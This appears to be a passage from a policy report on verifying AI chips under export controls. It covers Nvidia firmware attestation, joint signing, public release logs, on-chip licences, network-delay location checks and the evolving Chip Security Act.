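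4. Attestation. A verifier asks the chip for a report, and the chip returns a list of hashes signed with the attestation key. The verifier follows the certificates up to Nvidia's root certificate and asks an Nvidia server whether Nvidia has cancelled any of them. It then downloads the hashes it should expect from another Nvidia server and compares the two lists.

The newer Blackwell chips also produce signed reports whose signatures trace back to the manufacturer's root key, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). Most proposals for checking a chip's location rely on the same keys.

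A customer might try to bypass the start-up checks by installing an old version of the firmware that has a valid signature and a known flaw. Rollback protection prevents this. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) explains that the chip keeps a version number in secure memory and will not run firmware with a lower number. Nvidia seems to apply something like this to its servers. The company's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns that a Hopper server on firmware version 1.8.0 or later does not support downgrading to 1.7.1 or earlier.

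The verifier can be a company other than Nvidia. Intel (2026) offers a service that checks H100 and B200 chips together with the confidential part of the server that uses them. But any such service still needs Nvidia to supply the certificates and the correct hashes.

### Whose rules these checks protect

Suppose a rule requires exported chips to slow down when a customer links more than 512 of them together. A neocloud in Jakarta wants a bigger cluster, so one of its engineers edits the firmware to remove the cap. The chip won't start with the edited firmware, because the firmware has no valid signature. If the engineer finds a flaw that lets it run anyway, the hashes in the next report should reveal the change.

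Nvidia could remove the same cap in an afternoon. It would write and sign a new version of the firmware and add its hashes to the list that verifiers download, and every check would then pass. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, write that a chip will "always run only authenticated and uncorrupted firmware", where "authenticated" means signed by Nvidia. The company's product page for its attestation software likewise tells customers that they can prove their hardware is "genuine and running authentic NVIDIA firmware".

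This system protects a chip supplier's rules from its customers but does little to protect a government's rules from the supplier. Nvidia built it for confidential computing, which treats the cloud company as a potential attacker. Gu and colleagues describe the assumed attacker as someone who controls the server and may install other firmware, tap the cables or remove the chip. Nvidia has little reason to cheat in that setting, but it may have a reason when a rule reduces its sales.

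A regulator could better detect tampering on existing chips by keeping its own list of approved firmware hashes. If Nvidia sent one good customer firmware without the cap, that customer's chips would pass Nvidia's check but fail the regulator's. This is cheap and seems the obvious place to start.

Checking a chip's firmware hashes against approved versions has two weaknesses. An approved version might read a settings file that lifts the cap for one customer, and the hashes would stay the same unless the chip also hashed the settings. The regulator also has to trust that the chip hashes the firmware it is actually running, but Nvidia designed the part that does the hashing too and keeps most of it closed. Gu and colleagues scanned about 4.2 million locations in the H100's control space with its confidential mode on, and found 1,042 that still returned values to the server's owner. They could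 not tell what many of these were for, and asked Nvidia to explain them. This illustrates how hard it is for an outsider to rule out a hidden function, though it is not evidence that one exists.

### A limit that Nvidia lifted by accident

Nvidia has already accidentally undone one of its own restrictions. In February 2021, when cryptocurrency miners were buying up the graphics cards that gamers wanted, it launched the RTX 3060 with a limit that roughly halved the card's speed at mining Ethereum. A spokesman said that a secure handshake between driver, chip and firmware prevented anyone from removing the limit. The following month, Nvidia published a test version of its driver that let some cards mine at full speed. Nvidia said it had included internal development code by mistake and withdrew the driver, but miners had already downloaded it. In October 2022, after Ethereum had stopped using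 miners, Nvidia deliberately removed the limit with an ordinary driver update.

Nvidia was entitled to do that because the limit was its own. But a government's cap built the same way would also last only as long as the company kept it in each release. The accident in March 2021 shows that the cap could disappear even if the company meant to comply.

Signing keys held by a single company can also be stolen. In February 2022 hackers broke into Nvidia, demanded that it remove the mining limit, and leaked two of its old certificates for signing Windows software. Other criminals soon used the certificates to make malware look like Nvidia software. The hackers do not appear to have obtained the keys for the chips' own firmware, which would have been far worse.

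### Signatures from several parties

A chip could require more than one signature on an update. In Petrie and Aarne's design for open verification hardware, an update takes effect only after "a sufficient number of pre-specified stakeholders" have authorised it. Different kinds of update could need different approvers.

Suppose a chip holds three public keys, belonging to the supplier, the regulator and an independent laboratory, and accepts firmware signed by any two of them. The supplier prepares a version that fixes a crash and also lifts the cluster cap for one customer's serial numbers. It can't install this version with its own signature alone, but it could if either the regulator or the laboratory signed because it was careless, bribed or loyal to the supplier.

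Suppose, for illustration, that the regulator and the laboratory each have a 5% chance of signing a bad update and a 10% chance of failing to sign an urgent security fix in time, and that their mistakes are unrelated. Under the two-of-three rule, a dishonest supplier needs only one of them to sign its bad update, so its chance of success is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. An honest supplier's fix is late only if both fail to sign in time, which has a chance of 0.1², or 1%.

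| Signatures the chip requires | Supplier's bad update gets through | Urgent fix is late | Regulator and laboratory can act without the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier only | 100% | 0% | No |
| Any two of the three | 9.75% | 1% | Yes |
| Supplier and regulator | 5% | 10% | No |
| All three | 0.25% | 19% | No |

Against a dishonest supplier, the two-of-three rule is therefore weaker than requiring both the supplier's and the regulator's signatures. Its advantage is that one slow office can't hold up a fix while attackers are exploiting the flaw. The rule depends on the laboratory being independent of the supplier. If the laboratory earns most of its income from the supplier, and this raises its chance of signing a bad update from 5% to 50%, the supplier will get one approved more than half the time.

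A sensible compromise would be to require all three signatures for the parts of the firmware that carry out the rule, and two for everything else. The designer would have to separate those parts so that an update to the memory code couldn't change the cap. Changes to the list of signers would also need all three signatures. Petrie and Aarne note that an update could change the rules for accepting later updates, so under a plain two-of-three rule the supplier and the laboratory could remove the regulator's key.

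Joint signing stops the supplier from changing firmware alone, and it makes a single stolen key useless. It doesn't stop changes that the other signers approve without understanding. They receive a file of machine code, and to know what it does they need the source code and a way to compile it into exactly the same file. A supplier might also rush them by sending a large update on a Friday evening and warning that hackers are already using the flaw it fixes. Few officials would want to be responsible for refusing that update.

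Existing chips can't reliably require a second signature on their firmware, because the unalterable code that checks the first piece of firmware checks it only against the supplier's key. Nvidia could add a check for a second signature in later firmware, but it could also remove it. A lasting change needs new chips. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that designers would take one to four years to add new security hardware to all the leading accelerators, and that the new chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to replace older ones in the most advanced AI work.

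### Public logs of every release

Append-only logs could protect a compute provider's usage records, and they can also protect firmware. The supplier would publish the hash of every release in a public log, and a verifier would accept a chip's report only if the hash of the chip's firmware was in that log. A special version made for one customer would then either fail the check or be visible to everyone.

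Apple has run such a system since 2024. Its Private Cloud Compute service handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, on servers that Apple designs and operates. Apple puts the hashes of all the servers' software in a public append-only log, and promises to publish the software within 90 days so that outsiders can inspect it. Before the phone sends a request, it checks that the server has attested to running software listed in the log, and it encrypts the request so that only such a server can read it. Apple offers up to $1 million to anyone who finds a serious way round these protections.

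Apple's approach is a useful precedent for Google's TPUs and other cases in which one company designs the chip and runs the data centre. Apple would find it hard to put altered software on a few servers to read one person's requests. The main weakness is that Apple also writes the iPhone software that checks the servers. Under a compute rule, the regulator would run the checks, so the supplier couldn't quietly weaken them.

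Public logs have helped expose website certificates issued without permission. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates to vouch for the identity of websites, and a false one for google.com could let a criminal impersonate Google. In September 2015, Google found in the logs that Symantec, then one of the largest authorities, had issued certificates for google.com without permission. Symantec said they were for internal testing. Google might never have known about them without the logs.

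Google knew at once that those certificates were wrong because it hadn't asked for them. Problems in firmware are harder to spot. If the supplier sends every customer a version with a loophole in it, the log will list that version as usual, and somebody still has to read the code and notice the loophole. The supplier might also show the regulator one log and its customers another, so they must compare the log's latest hash from time to time. A log also can't reveal a function built into the circuits.

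Still, a public log costs little and causes no delays. It also works on chips already in use, because the verifier does the extra checking and the hardware stays the same. A government that can't wait several years for chips with three keys should ask for a public log now.

### Open designs and independent review

Somebody still has to examine the code, and open designs let anyone do it. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia launched Caliptra in 2022 as an open *root of trust*, the small part of a chip that everything else depends on for its security. Designers build this block of circuitry into a larger chip, where it holds the chip's identity, measures the firmware and signs the attestation reports. Caliptra's makers publish the circuit design and the code that runs on it.

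Caliptra is also a working example of joint signing. Its firmware must carry the manufacturer's signature, and the machine's owner can require a second one. Under a compute rule, the second signature would need to come from a regulator instead, since the owner is one of the parties that might tamper with the chip.

With an open root of trust such as Caliptra, researchers could find a secret command that makes the chip report false hashes if the supplier had put it in the published design. But they couldn't easily tell whether the factory had built that design. To check a finished chip, a laboratory has to strip it layer by layer under an electron microscope, which destroys that chip and leaves the others untested. Caliptra also covers only a small part of an accelerator. If the supplier hid a loophole in the closed firmware that enforces the cluster cap, Caliptra would report the firmware's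 hash correctly, but the hash wouldn't reveal the loophole.

Since 2023 the Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware, has run a scheme for independent review of closed firmware. Approved security companies read a manufacturer's confidential source code and sign a short public report that includes the hash of the version they read. A customer or regulator can compare this hash with the one the chip reports to see whether the firmware now running has been reviewed.

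Such a review can find a loophole shipped to every customer, which a log would not reveal. But the manufacturer chooses the reviewer from the approved list and pays for the work, and the scheme is designed to find security flaws that an attacker could use. A setting that exempts one customer from a government rule might not count as a flaw. The regulator would have to choose the reviewer itself and ask it to look for defeat devices as well. Each new version would need at least a partial review, since the manufacturer could add a loophole after the previous one.

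Outsiders can sometimes find hidden functions without the source code. In 2022 a Polish workshop serviced several trains made by Newag and couldn't get them to start again. It hired a group of security researchers, who spent months working out what the trains' software did. They reported finding code that stopped a train from running after it had stood for days in a rival's workshop, which the software identified by its GPS coordinates. Newag denied putting the code there and sued the researchers. Accelerators are harder to examine than trains, but the case suggests that a supplier that hides such a function runs some risk of being caught even if no law gives anyone access to its code.

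### Chips that need a licence to run

The cap on cluster size is a fixed restriction. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a more flexible one, in which a chip works only while it has a current licence. The licence is a small signed file that the chip reads. It is separate from the export licences that BIS issues to companies, though a government could make one depend on the other.

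In this design, a licence allows the chip to do a certain amount of work. A meter on the chip counts the work, and when the allowance runs out, a throttle slows or stops the chip until the operator loads a new licence. The licence is a file that the operator can carry into the data centre on a disk, so the chip needs no outside connection.

O'Gara and colleagues report an argument that clock cycles, the steady ticks that pace a chip's calculations, are a good thing to meter because they are fairly easy to count and hard to falsify. An H100 runs at about 1.8 billion cycles a second. A licence for 4.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> cycles would therefore allow about 30 days of continuous running, during which the chip could perform at most 2.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations on 16-bit numbers. A designer could also meter energy use or memory transfers, so that an operator who defeated one meter would still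 be limited by another.

An operator might try to cheat with the licence itself, and the design has an answer to each of the obvious methods:

- It might forge a licence. The chip holds the issuer's public key in memory that nobody can change, so it can check the signature.
- It might load an old licence again. Each licence has a number, and the chip accepts only a higher number than the last one it used.
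- It might copy a licence to other chips. Each licence names the one chip for which it is valid.

Attacks on the meter or the throttle are more of a problem. For example, cutting the power at the right moment might keep the chip from recording what it has used. O'Gara and colleagues regard both preventing these attacks and issuing licences to hundreds of thousands of chips as open research problems. A cluster of 100,000 chips on 30-day licences would need more than 3,300 new licences every day. Longer licences would need renewing less often, but would also let a smuggler use a stolen chip for longer.

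Intel has already sold server processors with features that stay locked until the customer buys a licence. Petrie and Aarne think a firmware update might add periodic authorisation to existing accelerators, though it would be only as secure as the accelerators' existing hardware.

On-chip licences would work best against thieves, who can't request a renewal. They would work less well against a provider that moves its chips to Shenzhen and keeps renewing their licences as if they were in Jakarta, unless the issuer can check where the chips are. They would hardly restrain the chip supplier. If Nvidia alone signs the firmware that reads the licences, it can release a version that accepts expired ones, no matter who issues the licences.

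In 2025 Reuters reported that Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who designed chips when he worked as a physicist, planned a bill that would have regulators write rules on tracking chips and preventing unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act, which he helped introduce that May, covers only tracking and, as the news site Infobae points out, wouldn't disable a diverted chip.

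In November 2026 Foster said he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), the bill would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and the chip would have to verify the licence before it could connect. The announcement leaves open who would issue the licences, how long they would last and what would happen to a hospital's chips if a renewal came late. If "connect" means each chip must contact a server every time it starts, the scheme would give the issuer much more immediate control than O'Gara and colleagues' design does.

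### The back-door objection

To many buyers, a function that lets the US government stop their chips is a back door, whatever its purpose. China raised this objection in July 2025, when its regulators summoned Nvidia to answer questions about the H20. According to Fortune (2025), the regulators cited unnamed American experts as saying that Nvidia had mature technology to track, locate and remotely disable its chips, and they mentioned the American proposals for compulsory tracking. Foster had made a similar point in favour of his bill, telling Reuters that much of the tracking technology was already in Nvidia's chips, and independent experts agreed with him.

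Nvidia replied in English and Chinese that its chips have no back doors, kill switches or spyware. 3DTested reports that Nvidia also urged American politicians to drop plans to put tracking or disabling functions in hardware, which it called "a gift to hackers and hostile actors".

Outsiders can't fully check the denial because most of the firmware is closed, but it is plausible. Nvidia delivers much of its firmware with the driver, which the data centre's operator installs, so a chip that stays offline with its old software has no obvious way to receive an order to stop. But Nvidia could write new firmware that stops a chip on command, and its customers' chips would accept it as genuine, so a buyer in Beijing has to trust future versions as well as the current one.

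The security argument is serious because attackers can hijack systems built for the authorities. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders took over the police wiretapping function in Vodafone's Greek telephone exchanges and used it to tap more than 100 phones, including the prime minister's. A licensing system for chips would be at least as attractive a target, because anyone who could shut it down for long enough would stop data centres all over the world, including some that run hospitals, banks and power grids.

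The government that issues the licences could also abuse them. It might refuse to renew them for an ally during a trade dispute, or for an American company whose owner had annoyed the president. O'Gara and colleagues, who favour more research on these functions, accept that such central control could lead to surveillance and restrict lawful business and personal freedom. The US government's changes of policy on the H20 would give a foreign buyer reason to doubt that its renewals depended only on security. The buyer could instead choose Huawei's chips, over which the United States would have no control.

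Defenders of these functions propose several remedies, including publishing the code so that researchers can confirm it does only what the government says. This largely answers the fear of a secret function, although the circuits would still be hard to check. It does not address the power to refuse a renewal, which would be publicly known from the start.

They also propose keeping the function narrow. A meter that counts clock cycles doesn't need to read anybody's data, which is a good answer to the fear of spying, and a small program gives hackers less to attack. But even a very simple function can stop the chip, and whoever signs the firmware can broaden the function later. Requiring joint signatures helps limit such changes, and it restrains the government as much as the supplier. A two-of-three rule would be a mistake in this respect, because it would let the regulator and the laboratory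 change the firmware without the supplier's consent.

The most useful response is to leave out remote shut-off. With offline licences, no message can stop a chip before it uses up its allowance. A thief with the issuer's key could give himself licences but couldn't revoke anyone else's. A government that wanted to cut off a country would have to wait for the current licences to run out. If chips renewed every 30 days on different dates, half of them would still be running after about two weeks. With one-year licences, half would still be running after about six months, which would give courts or diplomats time to act, though a smuggler would get the same six months. Several governments could also issue licences jointly, as O'Gara and colleagues suggest, so that no single government could refuse a renewal.

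Nvidia has argued that optional software under the customer's control is different from a function built into every chip. The difference is real but has narrowed. In November 2026 the company made its tracking software compulsory for Southeast Asian cloud companies that want to be official partners, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026). The software doesn't share a chip's location with Nvidia or the US government by default, and neither can use it to stop the chip.

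The objection has little force against attestation, public logs and firmware review, because none of these lets anyone switch off a chip. It is much stronger against licences. Open code and offline renewal reduce the danger from hackers and sudden political decisions, but the government can still refuse to renew a licence, because the scheme is meant to give it that power. Requiring licences for every advanced chip, as Foster's announcement seems to propose, is therefore hard to justify. Licences are easier to defend for chips that the government would otherwise not let the buyer have, because a buyer who dislikes the terms is no worse off than under a ban.

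## Verifying where chips are

Most export rules depend on which country a chip is in, but shipping papers only show where it was meant to go. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group, describes the usual smuggling method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A company in Malaysia or another third country imports chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. A shipment may contain a handful of chips or 10,000. Transformer also cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. According to Infobae, Nvidia told MIT Technology Review in October 2026 that the known diversion was insignificant compared with the computing power China already had.

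A satellite positioning receiver in each server would not reliably show where the chips are, because the signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake. The leading alternative is to send the chip a message over the network and time the reply.

### How a delay limits the distance

The check has four steps:

1. The verifier sets up a *landmark server* at a place it knows exactly, say a building in Singapore.
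2. The server sends the chip a new random number, called a challenge, and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
4. The server stops the clock and checks the signature against the public key for that chip.

Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the reply in advance. The signature identifies the chip, and the clock limits how far away it can be. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, and the message has to go both ways, so:

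distance ≤ 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip that should be in Kuala Lumpur responds to the Singapore server in 8 milliseconds, it is at most 800 km from the server. A chip in Shenzhen, some 2,600 km from Singapore, would need at least about 26 milliseconds to respond, however good its connection.

| Place | Distance from Singapore (km) | Shortest round trip through fibre (ms) | Shortest round trip through air (ms) |
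|---|---|---|---|
| Kuala Lumpur | 320 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| Bangkok | 1,430 | 14.3 | 9.5 |
| Hainan, southern China | 2,000 | 20 | 13 |
| Shenzhen | 2,600 | 26 | 17 |

The last column matters because radio signals travel through air at about 300 km per millisecond, and some financial traders already use chains of radio towers to send data faster than fibre can. A cautious verifier would assume the higher speed. The reply from Kuala Lumpur would still rule out China, since 8 milliseconds is too short for a round trip to Hainan even at that speed.

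Replies take longer on real networks than in the table because cables rarely run straight, messages queue at busy routers, and the chip needs time to compute its signature. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the fibre limit. If congestion stretched the reply from Kuala Lumpur to 30 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 3,000 km of the server, which includes Shenzhen. The server can repeat the challenge a hundred times in a day and keep the fastest reply, because one quick reply is enough to show that the chip is close.

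All these delays make a chip look farther away than it is, so a fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow one is hardly any evidence of where it is. If a rule required proof of smuggling, an operator could avoid penalties just by having a bad connection. It makes more sense to require the operator to produce a fast reply by a deadline, and to explain why if it can't.

The verifier takes a risk if it subtracts the time that a chip normally takes to sign, because somebody could find a way to sign faster. If signing normally takes 5 milliseconds, the subtraction lowers the distance limit by 500 km, and a chip that signs faster could be up to 500 km beyond the new limit.

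Each server gives a circle that the chip must be inside, so using several servers narrows the chip's location to where the circles overlap. It also helps if one server has a poor connection, because another may have a good one. Extra servers are most useful near a border. Hanoi is only about 140 km from China, so even a server in the same city would need a reply within 1.4 milliseconds to rule China out, and computing the signature alone might take longer than that. In Malaysia the method has plenty of room for error. It isn't precise enough anywhere to show that a chip has moved from an approved data centre to another across town.

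A 2004 test used a version of this method to locate ordinary internet computers. The median error was below 25 km in western Europe and below 100 km in the United States, but the test used dozens of servers, and the computers' owners had no reason to hide them. Researchers have since demonstrated the method on H100 chips, using rented Google cloud servers as landmarks, according to Transformer. Nobody seems to have published error rates from a large trial in working data centres, where firewalls and uncooperative operators would be part of the test.

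### Who could falsify the result

A data-centre operator can't shorten the delay. Even if it put another computer next to the landmark server to relay the messages, they would still have to travel to the chip and back. To make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Malaysia, the operator would need something in Malaysia to sign in its place. The check therefore depends on the secret key staying inside the chip and on the firmware using the key only as it should.

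The chip designer could let another machine answer in a chip's place, because it made the key and signs the firmware. But that would be a serious conspiracy with a real chance of being exposed.

If the designer also runs the landmark servers, it can cheat far more easily, because the signature proves which chip replied but not how long the reply took. Only the server's clock measures the delay, and whoever runs the server can write down 8 milliseconds instead of 38. A regulator who later receives the records can check the signatures but has no way to check the times.

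BIS could close that gap by running its own landmark servers. Nvidia would have to give BIS the certificates that link each chip's public key to its serial number. BIS could then send the challenges, time the replies and check the signatures itself. It would still depend on Nvidia's factory and firmware, but not on Nvidia's report of the results. IAPS estimates that a worldwide network would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total.

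Renting landmark servers from a cloud company, as in the H100 demonstration, would be quicker and cheaper, but it would be a poor way to check that company's own chips. If BIS used Google's landmark servers to check chips in Google's data centres abroad, Google would control both ends of the measurement.

### Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025 Nvidia introduced a product of this kind, later known as Fleet Intelligence. According to TRT World, it was an optional program that customers would install themselves. It used the confidential-computing functions in Nvidia's chips and estimated a chip's location from the delay in its communications with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia planned to support its Blackwell chips first and was looking at ways to include the older Hopper and Ampere generations. Nvidia publicly described the program mainly as a way for customers to track the health and inventory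 of their chips. According to Infobae, Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the program could show which country a chip was in but would not say whether it was useful against smuggling.

Nvidia became more open about this a year later. On 30 November 2026, the day before Jensen Huang's first interview with House investigators, it announced that it would require some neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the program will verify which chips these companies have, and where, for Commerce Department audits. Nvidia also said that it would visit customers' sites after delivery, and that Fleet Intelligence already covered more than 100,000 data-centre processors. That is a small share of the millions Nvidia has sold.

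The announcement is a meaningful change, since an optional tracker is useless against a customer who plans to smuggle. But BIS still depends on Nvidia and its customers for the evidence. The servers that TRT World described belong to Nvidia. Because the program keeps locations private by default, the operator seems to hold the results until an audit. Nvidia then verifies the identity and location of the hardware during the audit, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*. BIS would therefore rely on a company that earned money from the sale to confirm that nothing had gone wrong with it.

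This may work well enough against a small neocloud that deceives Nvidia. It gives much less protection if somebody at Nvidia would prefer not to find out, which senators accused the company of in the Megaspeed case. Nvidia could answer much of the criticism by letting BIS put its own landmark servers next to Nvidia's and compare the times.

It is also unclear what a neocloud risks by refusing the program or switching it off. TechRadar notes that Nvidia has not disclosed an enforcement procedure or any penalties. Nvidia could stop supplying the customer, as it did with Megaspeed, but it has not said it would.

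### When a chip stops answering

A smuggler's simplest response to a location check is to unplug the chip, but honest operators' chips often go offline too. Chips break down, lose their network connection during maintenance or sit in storage until a building is finished. Some data centres keep their machines off the internet for security.

Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s and reported that faulty chips interrupted the work 148 times in 54 days. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 chips would have about 17 such faults a day. Many of those chips would work again after a restart or a repair, so a regulator that treated every chip that stopped responding as stolen would raise so many false alarms that people would soon ignore them.

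The regulator could look for patterns in when and where chips stop responding. If 17 chips stop on the same day across eleven data centres, somebody is probably replacing broken parts, but an official should telephone on Monday if 2,000 stop at one site over a weekend. For single chips, the operator could have 30 days to get the chip responding again or show an inspector the dead one. Without the inspection, a smuggler could claim that the chips he had sold were broken and had been scrapped.

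The check's effectiveness depends on these details. A supplier could evade it by defining "offline for maintenance" broadly, without tampering with the firmware. So the regulator should set the deadline and write the definition, and the supplier should have to report all its silent chips, including the ones it thinks it can explain.

### From location checks to a list of options

Congress has been working on a legal duty to verify where chips are since May 2025, when Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025). That version would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every advanced AI chip before anyone exported it or transferred it abroad. Export licence holders would have had to promptly report to BIS any credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been the target of tampering.

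The bill did not say how to verify a location. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called on the government to explore location checks. The same month, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) added a list of acceptable methods and doubled the deadline to a year. It also removed instructions for Commerce to study ways of verifying what work a chip was doing and of altering the functions of illegally acquired chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill on 26 March 2026 by 42 votes to 0, according to The Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*.

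Representative Bill Huizenga then offered the measure as an amendment to the House's annual defence bill. This text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dates from 28 June and differs from the committee's version in a few important places.

| | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What exported chips need | Location verification | A mechanism to verify whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip | The same, so far as it fits the recommendations of a Commerce study |
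| Deadline for the requirement | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Reports to BIS | Compulsory when a licence holder has credible information of diversion or tampering | Compulsory when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is not diverted | Commerce may require them in the same case |
| Stronger mechanisms later | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them | Commerce may require them |

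Under the June text, a supplier could satisfy the requirement with a location check through a "trusted landmark server", using secure software or firmware, or with a periodic audit or inventory at the customer's site. It could also use a periodic statement from an American company, one of its subsidiaries or another company that Commerce considers reliable, confirming that the company can account for all its chips. Commerce could accept any other method that shows "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chips.

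Commerce would choose among these, and could choose differently for different regions and companies. That flexibility is reasonable, since it would be odd to treat a Microsoft data centre in Ireland like a two-year-old reseller in Penang. But it also makes the law's strength depend on decisions that officials have yet to make and that suppliers will lobby them about. Officials could require timed checks against landmark servers run by BIS, or little more than paperwork.

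The company statements deserve the most suspicion. The text requires the company to keep continuous and secure control of the chips and of their repair and disposal. Relying on a statement is a sensible way to save effort when the chips go to one of the big American cloud companies, because such a company is unlikely to smuggle its own servers to China. But it would still be certifying itself. Google, for example, designed its own chips, and would also operate them and sign the statement that none was missing.

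The weakening of the reporting duty also matters for tampering. The March version required the final rule to include this duty, but under the June version Commerce only "may" include it. The later wording is better in one respect than the original of May 2025, which required a company to report only when it had "credible information" and so gave it a reason not to look. The March and June versions cover any case in which a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be after a reasonable time for repairs, even if the chip has merely stopped responding. They also expressly cover evidence of attempts to disable, falsify or circumvent the check.

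Other parts of the bill grew stronger. The original would have let Commerce keep a record of every exported chip, with its location and current user, and demand the necessary information from licence holders. The June text would let Commerce demand that information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing the chips. The record could serve as the chip registry that Heim and colleagues suggest, but keeping it is optional in every version. Rehman argues that it should be compulsory, and also criticises the long deadlines and the lack of random inspections.

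The requirement would not apply to chips inside the United States, or to chips already abroad unless somebody re-exports or transfers them. Commerce could also waive any part of it after consulting three other departments and giving Congress 30 days' notice with a detailed analysis. It would also have to find, among other things, that the mechanisms placed an "undue burden" on American competitiveness and that its other export powers had not dealt with the problem of foreign chips. Those conditions are demanding, but they fit Nvidia's existing argument that restrictions help Huawei.

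### The timetable and the final bill

On 3 December 2026, shortly before the Senate hearing with Huang, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to put the Chip Security Act in the final defence bill. Eastland reported the next day that the Act had undergone "minimal changes", according to people familiar with the talks, and that it would direct Commerce to require a "location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. The word "or" suggests that the choice of methods has survived. Congressional leaders had not yet released the final text, so it is unclear whether reports of tampering will be compulsory.

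Both chambers still have to pass the defence bill, and the president has to sign it. Congress has passed one every year for half a century, so the act will probably become law. As of November, the administration had discussed the measure with lawmakers but not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times.

If the final bill keeps the June deadlines and becomes law in late December 2026, Commerce's report to Congress on possible mechanisms will be due in July 2027, its proposed rule in September and its final rule by the end of the year. A study of improvements would follow by the end of 2028, and any requirement to adopt them could come as late as the end of 2030. Commerce could act before these deadlines, but a company that wanted to sell chips without a location check would have most of 2027 to do it.

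The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the March version would cost BIS $12 million by 2031. That would pay for ten more employees to write the rules, process licence applications, find unlicensed exporters and prepare the reports. The figure includes nothing for landmark servers, and a worldwide network of them would cost more than $12 million in one year at the top of the IAPS estimate. BIS would therefore need more money to run its own checks, and without it would probably accept the suppliers' results.

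### Is it feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, opposed the bill in March 2026, arguing that its requirements were new, untested and potentially infeasible. Transformer reports that in July 2025 the association and other trade groups had written to the House committee, calling the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asking for a full technical review before any legislation. The June text partly meets that request by requiring Commerce to complete a study before it issues a rule.

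Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, gave MIT Technology Review a different account. He said that when he raised the requirements with Nvidia's representatives in technical discussions, they said that of course the company could do it. According to Infobae's report on the interview, Foster also said they never put anything in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster wants the bill to pass and there is no record of the conversation, so his account would be weak evidence on its own.

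But Nvidia's own product supports him. By December 2025 the company could estimate a chip's location from network delay, and a year later it was requiring customers to use the program that does this. The chips already have attestation keys, and Transformer reported that IAPS estimated the firmware update might cost less than $1 million and take as little as six months. Some critics replied that major changes to a chip's design take two or three years. That would be a good objection to a rule requiring new hardware, but the June text explicitly does not direct Commerce to impose one.

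The trade association's claim is easier to defend if it means that no one has shown the location check to work against a determined opponent. Finding which country a cooperative customer's chip is in is much easier than finding a chip whose owner has spent months trying to deceive the server. Fleet Intelligence does not settle whether the check would work in the harder case, and the lack of a large independent trial supports the association's claim. But the claim can hardly apply to the whole bill, because a supplier could comply by sending someone to count the chips.

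In September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared the costs and concluded that signals from the chip would be the cheapest option, according to MIT Technology Review's account in Infobae. That seems plausible, because landmark servers cost about the same whether they check a thousand chips or a million, while an inspector has to travel to every site. MIT Technology Review also considers the signals the hardest option to evade. If both judgements are right, Commerce would have little reason to let high-risk customers rely on occasional audits alone. It would be best to use signals and audits together, since an inspector can find broken chips that don't respond.

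Opponents also argue that a location check could make chips less secure. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that compulsory location functions would introduce weaknesses into the systems that run on American chips, including allies' systems. This is a fair concern about any new code, but a delay check needs little new code. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* also points out that the chip can confirm its location without sending any of the customer's data.

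Some critics have compared the bill with the Clipper Chip, a 1990s device that let American police read encrypted messages. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that the text explicitly forbids back doors of that kind. This overstates the protection, at least in the June version. That version says only that nothing in it should be read as directing Commerce to require a function that may hinder the chip, such as a kill switch, or that meaningfully undermines its security. Commerce may still have the power to require such functions under another law, and the same passage preserves its other enforcement powers. If Congress wants to reassure foreign buyers, it should prohibit Commerce from requiring these functions.

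### Chips that stay put, and chips that don't come back

A perfect location check would not have settled the Megaspeed case. If the company's chips stayed in Malaysia while Chinese customers rented them over the network, every chip could have passed the check by responding to a server in Kuala Lumpur within a few milliseconds. A location check doesn't show who is using a chip, so BIS has to use customer records to enforce the November rule on remote access. The check would still give some assurance that the data centre has the chips its records describe.

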